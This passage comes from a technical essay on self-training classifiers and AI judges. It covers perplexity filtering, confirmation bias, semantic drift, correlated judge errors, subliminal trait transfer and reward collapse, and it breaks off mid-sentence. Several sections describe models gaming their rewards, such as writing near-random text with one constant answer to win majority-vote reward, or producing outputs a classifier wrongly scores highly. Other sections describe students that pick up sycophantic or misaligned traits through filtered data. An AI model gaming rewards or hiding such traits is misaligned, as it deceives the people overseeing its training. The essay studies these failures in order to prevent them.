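Without steering, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. After weak steering it was much less toxic than the clean model, with almost the same loss on ordinary text. A 4chan share of about 10% worked best, and above that the steered models became more toxic again. The models were small and 4chan is an extreme source of toxic text, so the best share could be quite different for other models and data. Toxicity is also a behaviour, which a developer can suppress after training, so the result gives no reason to leave instructions for making weapons in a corpus, where the aim is to keep that knowledge out of the model.

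Young's procedure uses the same model to classify documents and as the clean end product, but these studies suggest using two separate models. The classifier can train on the whole corpus, including harmful documents, while the model released to the public trains only on documents that pass the filter. The final model might then classify some documents in its own corpus as harmful, but classifying them all as acceptable would not be evidence that the corpus was clean.

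### Unfamiliar text

A defender of the procedure could reply that a model doesn't need to have been trained on harmful text to detect it, because a model trained on clean text might give low probability to harmful text. This is easy to measure with perplexity, which is high when a language model gives low probability to the words of a text. *Perplexed by Quality* (Jansen, Tong and colleagues, 2022) describes a common filter of this kind, in which developers train a small language model on a clean source such as Wikipedia and remove web documents with high perplexity. The developers of the corpus behind BLOOM, a large multilingual model, used this method.

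Perplexity measures how unfamiliar a text is to a model, and harmful text can look ordinary. Instructions for poisoning someone, written in the style of an encyclopedia, might have low perplexity, while a poem, a page in dialect or a table of football results might have high perplexity. Repeated filtering would make this worse, because each round would remove some unusual documents and the next model would assign high perplexity to a wider range of text. The corpus could shrink towards a single style without becoming any safer.

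Jansen and colleagues did the reverse. They trained their small model only on adult and harmful web pages and flagged documents with low perplexity. In their tests, this reached a macro F1 of up to 0.99 and flagged about 1% of a gigabyte of web text. Classifiers trained on labelled tweets scored around 0.9 on other tweets but flagged three quarters of the same web text, which can't be right. The 0.99 is probably too high as well, because the harmful test pages came from a web crawl and the harmless ones from other collections, such as Wikipedia and company emails. The model may partly have learned to recognise web pages.

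## How labelling errors grow and spread

Jansen and colleagues' filter may partly have learned to recognise web pages instead of harmful text. A student model trained on its labels would learn the same error, which could not be detected from the labels alone. Over repeated rounds, a model can also become more confident in its mistakes, stop recognising a rare category or slowly change what a category means. If the model that checks the labels makes the same mistakes, the developer may not notice these problems.

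### Confident mistakes that confirm themselves

Self-training usually keeps the labels the model is most confident in. Training on a wrong label makes the model more confident in it, so the label is more likely to be kept in the next round, an effect called confirmation bias.

*PIEClass* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) studied how labelling errors grow on news articles and reviews, starting with only the category names. A pretrained model matched each text to the most likely name, and the most confident 10% of the labels became the first training set. In plain self-training, the classifier then relabelled the corpus in rounds, keeping a larger share of its labels each time. On Yelp business reviews, the accuracy of the kept labels fell quickly as their number grew.

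Some of that fall was unavoidable, because a larger training set has to include less certain labels. Another run, in which Zhang and colleagues capped the selection at the most confident 20% of a news corpus, gives clearer evidence of confirmation. The classifier's macro F1 fell from 0.847 after the first round to 0.815 after the second and 0.775 after the third, then levelled off at 0.780. They attribute this to the fixed cutoff, which selects almost the same texts every round, so the classifier fits them more and more closely.

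The next table compares two kinds of self-training with training a classifier once on the first labels. The scores are micro F1, which equals accuracy when every text has exactly one category.

| Dataset | Trained once | Plain self-training | Self-training with agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, 4 topics | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.884 |
| 20 Newsgroups, 5 topics | 0.739 | 0.736 | 0.816 |
| New York Times, 9 topics | 0.776 | 0.757 | 0.832 |
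| New York Times, 26 topics | 0.838 | 0.853 | 0.910 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.957 |
| IMDb reviews | 0.870 | 0.846 | 0.931 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.937 |

On four of the seven datasets, plain self-training was no better than training once. The version in the last column adds three classifiers in each round, each fine-tuned in a different way from the main one on a random 1% of the candidate labels. It keeps a label only if all four classifiers agree on it with high confidence. A given wrong label has about a 0.03% chance of landing in two or more of the three samples, so the extra classifiers rarely learn the same isolated mistake, but they would all still learn a common one like the football tables. Zhang and colleagues matched the method with about 600 human labels on AG News and 1,000 on IMDb, so it saves less human work than one might expect.

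Liu, Desrosiers and colleagues (2021), in *Segmentation with mixed supervision*, tested whether errors accumulate in a different task, marking the left ventricle of the heart on medical scans. Three scans had complete labels and fifteen had only a few labelled pixels. They used a model to fill in the missing labels, trained a new model from scratch on the result, and repeated the process. Results improved in the first rounds but soon levelled off and then got worse. Training pushes the average error towards zero on the fully labelled scans, but not on the unlabelled pixels in the other scans, so a consistent mistake there can survive every round.

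Firm labels make this worse by forcing an early decision. If a model gives a pixel a 51% chance of belonging to the heart and that becomes a firm "yes", training pushes the model's score for the pixel upwards with a strength of 1 − 0.51 = 0.49. Liu and colleagues instead minimised entropy, a measure of uncertainty, which also rewards confident predictions. At 51%, entropy minimisation pushes the score upwards with a strength of only 0.01, so better evidence from elsewhere can still determine the prediction. At 90%, the strength is 0.20, twice that of a firm label.

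Their full method scored 87 out of 100 for overlap with the correct outline, compared with 74 for one round of retraining on firm labels. But the full method relied on guidance from a second part of the network, which trained only on the complete labels. When they added the entropy term to an ordinary network without this guidance, its score fell from 57 to 43.

A rise in average confidence is weak evidence that labels are improving, because confirmation bias also raises confidence. The model's mistakes on the anchor set are more informative. If the model grows more confident in those mistakes from one generation to the next, or if the selected training set hardly changes, more rounds are unlikely to help.

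### Minority categories that disappear

A model can also distort its training data by always choosing the most likely label. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, imagine a program that tags photos. Some of the tagged photos end up online and then in the training data for the program's next version. Suppose two thirds of the female health workers in a set of photos are nurses and the rest are doctors, but the photos don't show which is which. The program is most accurate if it labels them all "nurse", which is right 67% of the time.

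Suppose each round adds as many model-labelled photos as there were in the original set. The share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83% after one round and 89% after two. After t rounds, the share labelled "doctor" is

(1/3) / (t + 1)

or 3.3% after nine rounds. A pipeline that relabels its whole pool each time would lose all the doctors in these photos in the first round.

If the model instead assigns labels at random in the proportions it learned, the nurses' share stays at 67%, but labels on individual photos become less accurate. A random label is right only (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 56% of the time.

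Taori and Hashimoto turn this into a general condition. They call a training procedure consistently calibrated if the average of some measured quantity, such as the share of "nurse" labels, differs by at most δ between the training data and the model's own labels. This has to hold for any labelling of the same kind of items. If each round adds m items labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the model's share will never be further from the true share than

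δ × (m + k) / m

no matter how many rounds follow. With δ at two percentage points and 80% of new labels from the model, the limit is ten points. If people add no new labels, m is zero and there is no limit. The proof also assumes that δ does not grow as the dataset does.

In one of the image collections used to test the bound, half the images were of dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it labelled as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. Its overall accuracy had improved by 1.6%, because the dataset had grown tenfold.

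The other collection showed people in various activities, and the researchers studied those in which 60–80% of the people were labelled as women. The average share was about 70%, but the first model labelled 90% as women. This makes δ 20 points and the bound 100 points, which is too loose to be useful. After 16 rounds, the share was 97% when the model supplied 80% of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Most of the distortion came from the first model, before any of its labels had entered the training data. In activities where most people were men, the predictions became more male.

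Taori and Hashimoto also trained a language model on its own sentence completions. When the model chose words by sampling from its probabilities, the average number of quotation marks per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When it searched for the most likely text, the average rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which was more than their estimate of the bound allowed.

Training the second version five times longer reduced the final figure to 0.8, because a model that memorises its training data tends to reproduce the proportions in it. But the longer training raised perplexity on new text from 32 to 599. In a classifier, memorising noisy labels would also undo the averaging that removes random errors.

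Soft labels are a less drastic remedy. A page with a 30% chance of belonging to a rare category then counts as 0.3 instead of a firm "no". But a universal classifier would need accurate probabilities for many categories at once.

Accuracy can rise while a minority class disappears from the labels, so developers should compare the share of "yes" labels with the share in the anchor set, separately for each category and for any groups they care about. The share can be too low or too high. Takahashi's self-trained linear classifiers, for example, assigned too many items to the rare class.

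### Categories that change their meaning

Some early systems for collecting facts from text started with a short list of examples, such as names of baked goods. They found phrases that often appeared around those words, used the phrases to find more words, and repeated the process. An ambiguous word can pull such a list towards a different subject, which researchers call semantic drift.

The best-known case is the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), a program at Carnegie Mellon University that began reading the web in 2010. It identified baked goods well until it added "internet cookies" to the category. Because people write about deleting their internet cookies, the program then treated "I deleted my files" as evidence that files were baked goods too. Tom Mitchell, who led the project and had earlier developed co-training with Blum, described the result as an avalanche of mistakes.

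Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) published a record of the program's first 66 rounds in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*:

| Rounds | Facts added | Estimated precision of these facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% |

Precision over the whole collection was still 74%, which does not show how poor the latest additions were. Drift was probably not the only reason for the decline, since a program that starts by adding the facts it is most confident about will run out of easy ones. But a developer would want to stop in either case, so it makes sense to check a sample of each round's new additions rather than of everything collected so far.

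NELL already had defences against drift. It combined several methods of extracting facts, and it had rules making some categories mutually exclusive, so a city could not also be a vegetable. The developers later added regular reviews in which people removed obvious errors. A universal classifier can use exclusion rules less because its descriptions often overlap. A web page can be about mathematics, suitable for schoolchildren and full of advertisements at the same time.

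Unlike a list of words, a universal classifier has a written description that stays the same from round to round. But the student learns what the description means from its training labels. If labels for "gives medical advice" gradually come to include recipes for healthy eating, the student will apply the description more broadly, and so will the next student. A developer can catch this by having a person check the items that only the newest generation accepts against the original description.

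### Errors that the checker shares

A second model checking the labels can catch only the mistakes it doesn't make itself, and different language models often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but without the true answers, there would be no way to know which one.

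For a simple model of this effect, let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. Then n judges carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten language models used as judges. The formula gives 3.5 independent judges, the same as their estimate. With that correlation, even hundreds of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found still stronger dependence in its panel, and its best single judge was more accurate than the panel's majority vote.

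This can mislead a developer choosing which student to promote. Suppose a checking model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no items, and its verdicts serve as the test labels. Student A is also wrong on 10% of items, and both are wrong on the same 8%. A therefore disagrees with the checker on only 2% + 2% = 4% of items and appears to be 96% accurate. Student B is wrong on only 5% of items, and its errors are independent of the checker's. It disagrees with the checker on 14% of items and appears to be 86% accurate, so the developer promotes A, the worse student.

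A comparison of two systems can also look more certain than it is if the analysis ignores the judges' shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that this alone made one system seem significantly better than another in up to 28% of their comparisons.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are most alike among models that share a developer or base architecture, and among accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Its similarity measure corrects for accuracy, so two models do not count as similar just because both are usually right, and it uses the models' probabilities as well as their final answers. In the same paper, students gained more from weak-to-strong training when they were less similar to their teachers.

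Using a different type of model does not reliably solve this problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically for judging. The two agreed with each other more than with human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors. Shared training or unstated conventions behind the human labels could explain this, but the study could not separate the two.

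Judges can also favour models related to them. Goel and colleagues found that language models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports a similar bias towards students trained on text written by the judge or a model from the same family. If a team uses the same model to label the training data and to choose the best student, it is therefore likely to overrate its pipeline.

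Trusted labels show which errors a teacher and student share. If the teacher is wrong on 10% of the anchor set and the student on 8%, independent errors would coincide on 0.8% of the items. If both are wrong on 5%, they share about six times as many errors as expected by chance. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set in this way to choose how to combine judges, but the set may be too small for rare categories. If 1% of items belong to a category, a random sample of 1,000 items contains about ten members, too few to tell whether two models miss the same kinds of members.

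### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can pick up a trait of its teacher that has nothing to do with the subject of the training data. Cloud, Le and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that is not a number, then train a student on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names owls more often than it did before training.

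The instruction slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for many tokens, including digits. A student with the same base model can learn to match those probabilities by making a similar internal change, which also affects its answers about animals. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives this explanation and describes the instruction as acting roughly like a fixed vector added to the teacher's internal activity. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises other work in which most of the effect disappeared when researchers masked the few tokens on which teachers with different traits would have predicted differently.

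A classifier's labels and scores can carry a trait, just as text can. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student write lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge that preferred one animal scored them. The student never saw anything the judge had written. They compared each student with one whose judge preferred a different animal. In 17 of 48 settings, the student's preference clearly shifted towards its own judge's animal. The judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, while for numbers the signal was in their size.

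The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals by about 7%. But when Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the students also picked up undesirable traits. Comparisons that record only which of two answers is better can also pass on a trait, and Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found that a second round sometimes strengthened it.

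Cloud and colleagues' theory and experiments suggested that transfer requires the teacher and student to share a base model. Later results are mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction, and Kim and Choi detected none with judges from the other model family. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer, using far more training runs and mostly very small models. The table shows how often a student trained on a teacher's numbers preferred the animal more than every control student did, and the median increase in those cases.

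| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the lowest of these rates is well above chance, so a shared base model is not necessary, but it makes a large difference when the student learns from finished text. When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs with the same base model. A yes-or-no classifier's soft label is a single probability, which gives the student far less information than probabilities for every possible next token.

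Subliminal learning can also be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied students trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. With a medium-sized addition, a preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. It rose much less when the addition was much larger or smaller. Without the system prompt used in training, the figure was only 12.9%, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues saw transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, so developers can't count on full training to prevent it.

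Filters raise a related concern, because choosing which data to train on can be enough to change a model. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on random numbers without using a teacher. They left out the numbers that they predicted would push a model away from a chosen animal, and this changed the animal that the models named as their favourite.

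*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a similar effect with ordinary text. The researchers selected 25,000 of 740,000 answer pairs from an existing dataset, according to how much an instruction to behave badly changed a small model's preference between the two answers. Training on these pairs made several student models more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear) or more misaligned than training on a random selection did. In both studies, the researchers chose the data specifically to produce the effect. An ordinary quality filter would probably produce it much less efficiently, but it also makes far more selections.

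Reading the labels will not reveal such a trait, because each label looks reasonable. To detect it, a developer can train a control student on labels from a neutral teacher and compare the two students' behaviour on unrelated questions. The questions need to be broad, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. Developers can also look for a trait directly, by examining the student's weight changes or searching for a text that describes the trait. Choosing a teacher and a student with different base models is an easy precaution that also reduces shared errors, but it does not protect against traits carried by the selection of data.

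### Learning to predict the labeller

A student can fit its labels by judging whether each item matches the description or by predicting the labeller's output. Both methods give the same answer wherever the labeller is right. Where the labeller's mistakes are predictable, training favours the second method because it matches more of the labels.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyses this problem, mainly for systems that know more than the people supervising them. A student that copies the football mistake may lack the information to correct it, but the paper is concerned with students that have the information and still give the answer they expect from the labeller. Making such a student more capable does not necessarily help, because it may also become better at predicting the labeller.

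The experiments on classifiers are more encouraging than one would expect from this argument. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones. However, they warn that human errors may be easier to imitate than a small model's, because pretraining data is full of human judgements. Canavan and colleagues' results on political statements also show that a model can follow political leaning instead of the facts even when it has not been trained on anyone's labels.

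A student's accuracy doesn't show how many of its teacher's mistakes it has copied. Suppose a teacher mislabels 100 of 1,000 anchor items, and two students each mislabel 80. The first repeats 75 of the teacher's mistakes and adds five of its own, while the second repeats 30 and adds 50. Both are 92% accurate, but the first has learned many more of the teacher's errors and would be of little use for checking the teacher's labels.

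A linear probe can show whether the student has information it isn't using. The developer trains the probe on the student's internal activity, using reliable labels for easy items, and then applies it to the items the student gets wrong. If the probe is often right about these, the student's answers probably reflect the labeller more than what the student has learned.

Burns and colleagues' confidence term discourages a model from imitating its labeller. Training on labels from several labellers that make different mistakes should also help, because copying any one of them would not reproduce all the labels.

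Both remedies are hard to verify when the trusted labels also contain mistakes. Zhang and colleagues quote a Yelp review that praises the omelette, the bacon and the server, and complains only that a sandwich was a little small for $10. Its ground-truth label in the dataset is "negative". If such mistakes follow a pattern, a student that learns to reproduce them will score higher than one that judges the reviews correctly.

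## Using the classifier's score as a training reward

A student trained to predict its labeller's labels copies whatever mistakes they contain. The danger is greater when another model is trained with reinforcement learning to get high scores from the classifier. For example, a classifier might mistake football tables for mathematics. When it labels web pages, this affects only the tables people have published. But if it rewards a model for writing mathematics, the model can get full reward by writing football tables, and training makes it write more of them. A mistake that affected very few web pages can end up affecting most of the model's outputs.

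### How selection finds the mistakes

Suppose 20% of a model's outputs are good and the classifier passes all of them. It rejects every bad output except one kind, which makes up 1% of all outputs and scores higher than anything good. A random passing output then has a 1 in 21 chance (4.8%) of being a false pass. If the model writes n outputs for each prompt and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, the kept output is a false pass with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

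| Outputs per prompt | Best-scoring output is good | Best-scoring output is a false pass | No output passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 79% |
| 5 | 64% | 5% | 31% |
| 20 | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 0% |
| 500 | 1% | 99% | 0% |

Selecting outputs by the classifier's score helps a lot in moderation, but strong selection leaves almost no good outputs. Training on the kept outputs makes this problem worse, because the model then produces false passes more often. If false passes rise from 1% to 10% of all outputs, the highest-scoring of 20 outputs is a false pass 88% of the time.

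The damage comes from false passes (bad outputs that the classifier accepts) that score higher than good outputs. If false passes scored no differently from good outputs, they would stay near 4.8% of the kept outputs. People checking the classifier should therefore read the outputs it scores highest, since a random sample of passing outputs would make it look quite accurate.

### Rewarding the majority answer

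The easiest source of rewards is the model itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter model answer each maths problem 32 times, and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. At first, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as in training with correct answers, and it peaked at roughly double the original model's. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, the peak came after 400 to 600 training steps. Accuracy then collapsed while the reward jumped, because the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, so its 32 answers matched and all earned the reward.

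*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps, a smaller model answered 0 to every science question. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that 68.4 grams were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer and received full reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compared majority voting with four rewards based on the model's own confidence. Nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse, and even the most stable one collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, because each extra token lowers that probability, while rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetitive text.

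They also proved that, if the majority answer to a problem stays the same, training drives its probability towards 1. For example, if each round doubled the odds of the majority answer, a probability of 40% would become 57%, 73% and 84% over three rounds, whether the answer was right or wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof. When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a confidence reward, only three of its answers changed between right and wrong. On the other 22, training only raised the probability of the answer that was already most likely.

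This doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to every problem. The number of problems matters. He and colleagues found that over 600 steps of majority-vote training, models didn't collapse with 32 or 128 problems but consistently collapsed with 512 or more. With 32 problems, scores on other tests improved even when nearly all the majority answers were wrong.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a simplified model with yes-or-no problems, half leaning each way. Each problem has its own adjustable parameter, and all of them share another that pushes every answer in the same direction, such as a general tendency to say "yes". With N problems, each problem's own parameter gets only 1/N of the training, while the shared one gets a push from every problem. Adding problems therefore slows down the individual decisions and gives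 a shared tendency longer to grow. With three votes per problem, collapse sets in when N exceeds roughly

2.6 / (λ²G), where G = ln(0.096 / (p(1 − p)(2p − 1)))

Here λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each answer, and p is the model's initial probability for the answer it prefers. With λ at 0.1, the limit is about 500 problems when p is 62% and about 4,500 when p is 73%. There is no limit when p is above 79%, because the shared parameter has less effect on confident answers.

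Ding found that, in a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back. But predictions made from the network before training were right no more often than always predicting collapse, so developers can't yet calculate a safe number of problems for a real model. The theory is still a reason for caution with universal classifiers, which may train on thousands of descriptions and could easily develop a general tendency towards "yes" or "no".

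Shafayat and colleagues found three partial remedies. The first is to stop training early, using a small labelled set to decide when. The second is to compute the majority answers once, with the original model, instead of updating them during training. This was about as accurate and much more stable. The third is to train on the easiest third of the problems, which can be chosen without true labels by how often the majority answer appears. This kept accuracy from collapsing over three passes through the data.

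### When the model also writes the questions

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also removes the need for existing problems. It starts with two copies of a language model. One, the Challenger, writes maths questions, and the other, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The Challenger earns the most reward when the Solver's most common answer appears half the time. The Solver then trains on the questions where three to seven of its ten answers match the most common one, which is used as the label.

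Three rounds raised a four-billion-parameter model's average maths score by about 6.5 points, but the labels became less accurate each round. Measured against GPT-4o's answers, 79% were correct in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The next table uses Google's Gemini as the reference and also shows a version in which one model played both roles.

| Round | Correct labels, two models | Maths score | Correct labels, one model | Maths score |
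|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

Some of the decline came from harder questions. The Solver from the first round got 59% of that round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. Wrong labels also do not fully explain why the models eventually got worse. The model with 4 billion parameters was still improving when fewer than half its labels were correct, while one with 0.6 billion started to decline when 71% were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that training only on self-made data may also reduce diversity and amplify a model's biases. Larger models took longer to decline, but every size they tested eventually did.

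Later versions bring back some human data. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the Challenger sees human-written examples, and the Solver trains on a mix of human and generated questions of medium difficulty. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts from a small set of easy labelled problems and labels harder ones. Its labels became more accurate over three rounds, whereas R-Zero's became less accurate. With labels for only 10% of the data, all easy problems, it beat ordinary reinforcement learning trained on fully labelled data.

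### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge becomes less useful as the generator improves. Once every output scores highly, the scores no longer show which outputs are better, and the generator may have found outputs that the judge scores too highly. One response is to alternate between training the generator on the judge's scores and training the judge on the generator's new outputs. But if the labels for those outputs come from the judge's own scores, this leads to confirmation bias.

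In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) generated pairs of answers in which the better one was known in advance. A language model answered a user's request, then wrote a similar but different request and answered that too. The second answer should be a poor response to the first request, so the first answer was labelled as better. The judge, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, compared each pair up to 15 times, writing out its reasoning. For each pair, the researchers kept one comparison that agreed with the label, or dropped the pair if none did. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the kept comparisons, and that copy judged the pairs in the next round.

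The judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of judging ability, rose from 75.4% to 83.9% after one round and 88.3% after five. Its agreement with people on another test, MT-Bench, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. GPT-4 scored just 79.1% there, so there may have been little room to improve. The judge may also have mainly got better at noticing answers to the wrong question, since that was the difference between the good and bad answers in its training pairs.

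The same method could produce training data for a universal classifier. A language model would write a text that fits a description, then alter the description until the text no longer fits. This gives one "yes" and one "no" for almost any category, but the accuracy of the labels depends on how well the model makes the change it was asked for.

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) puts such a judge into a loop with a Challenger and a Solver. The judge trains on two kinds of pairs. In the first, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver has trained to answer well. In the second, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt. The second kind matters because it exposes the judge to better answers than the Solver normally produces.

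The models kept improving for at least ten rounds, while earlier methods, including R-Zero, got worse after two. J-Zero also outperformed the earlier methods by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without. This is the best evidence so far that a judge and a generator can improve together. But the judge started as an existing reward model rather than from scratch, and the assumed orderings are only usually right. For example, assembled answers are probably longer, so a judge trained to prefer them might learn to reward length.

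### An earlier model judges text for a new one

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) moves the judge into pretraining, in a method called self-improving pretraining. The new model reads the beginning of a document and makes several attempts at the next 128 tokens. A finished model scores these attempts, the document's real continuation and a rewritten version of it for quality, safety or factual accuracy. The new model then trains on the winner. Real and rewritten text should win most often at first, and the new model's attempts should win more often as it improves.

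Unlike a filter, this method can keep an unsafe document and teach the new model to continue it safely. It also depends heavily on the judge, so Tan and colleagues trained one for the task. For quality, they had a larger model make real continuations worse, which again gave pairs where the better one was known. Before this training, the judge tended to prefer continuations that felt complete over ones that fitted the text. For safety, the larger model rated each passage eight times, and the researchers kept only the passages it rated the same way every time.

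The main tests used a model with 1.4 billion parameters that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. Compared with continued ordinary pretraining, the method improved factual accuracy by 36.2% and safety by 18.5%, both in relative terms, and the new model's text won up to 86.3% of quality comparisons. But the judges were much larger models, with 8 billion and 120 billion parameters. The results show that a strong model can improve the training of a much weaker one, which is easier than helping to train a successor better than itself.

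### The limit set by the checker

Model collapse is the deterioration that can follow when models train repeatedly on generated data. Checking the data can prevent it. In an arithmetic experiment in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on ten million unchecked examples was worse than the model that generated them, even though the generating model had trained on only a fiftieth as many. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. An imperfect checker also helped, starting at about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 means choosing examples at random and 1 means making no mistakes.

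Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what an imperfect checker does over many rounds. Their model predicts a number y from features x using a set of weights θ, which it first estimates from real data. It then generates new examples, and the next model trains only on those the checker accepts. The checker has its own central estimate of the weights, c, and accepts an example if

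|y − x·c| ≤ r‖x‖ + constant

The theory assumes that the true relationship is linear and that the true weights lie within a distance r of c. The checker outputs only "yes" or "no", and a smaller r makes it stricter.

In a single round, rejecting implausible examples reduces the random error left over from the small real dataset, but it also moves the weights towards c. The new model is better if the first effect outweighs the second. Each round shrinks the distance to c by at least a constant factor, apart from sampling noise, which disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. Over many rounds, the model therefore converges to c, even if c is wrong. A stricter checker makes the model converge faster, but still to c.

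Suppose a model has only one weight, its true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 11, and each round halves the weight's distance from 11. If the weight starts at 14, it moves to 12.5, 11.75 and 11.4, and its error falls from 4 towards 1. If it starts at 9.5, it moves to 10.25, 10.6 and 10.8. Its error first falls from 0.5 to 0.25, then rises towards 1, so stopping after one round would give a better model than continuing.

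Yi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a model that generates handwritten digits. The model started with 500 real images, then trained for 40 rounds on the 10% of its own images that a checker rated most realistic. With the strongest checker, it scored 21.2 on a measure where lower is better, almost as good as the 17.6 scored by a model trained on 60,000 real images. But that checker had been trained on the same 60,000 images, so the process passed on what the checker had learned from them. With weaker checkers, progress stopped early or reversed.

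The theory applies only roughly to language models, because they have no single correct set of weights. But it shows that a loop needs a checker with information the generator lacks.

### Checks that don't depend on a judge's opinion

The same disagreement came up in the discussion of *Bootstrapping Language Models* (harsimony, 2022), which argued that the quality of the filter limits how far a model can improve by training on its own outputs. The writer gwern replied that it is more useful to ask where new information comes from. Retraining on majority votes brings out an ability the model already has, which gwern called "a trick that only works once". A model that has never seen the gender of a French noun cannot work it out by voting. But a Go program can keep improving without outside data, because the rules determine who wins and the program can learn more about which moves are good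 from every new game.

He and colleagues make a similar case for rewards from outside the model. Finding a proof can take years, but software such as Lean can check one in seconds, and it stays just as reliable as the proofs get harder. Running a program against tests is also much easier than writing the program. This fits Yi and colleagues' theory, in which a loop with an exact check settles at the right answer.

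Checking an answer can be easier than producing one, even when the same model does both. He and colleagues trained models on 4,000 number puzzles, each of which asks for an expression that combines given numbers to equal a target. The model judged its own solutions, which requires only simple arithmetic. At around step 200, its verdicts became less accurate as it started to exploit its own checking, but they later recovered. The share of puzzles it correctly solved kept rising. A confidence reward did much worse. Self-checking was sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A base model with 1.7 billion parameters improved with only one of two checking prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions improved with both.

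How much this helps a universal classifier depends on the category. Software can check whether code passes a set of tests or whether a formal proof is valid, although a program can pass the tests and still fail on cases they don't cover. No such check exists for categories like "gives medical advice" or "is suitable for schoolchildren", where checking a verdict takes the same judgement as making it. If the judge gets such a category slightly wrong, a generator trained on its rewards will learn the judge's version of the category.

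## Where to spend human labels, and how to test a new generation

For categories that software can't check, some human labels are necessary, because unlabelled data can't always show whether a student is better than its teacher. Human labels are expensive, so it matters which items people label. A reasonable procedure for deciding whether a new classifier should replace the old one is:

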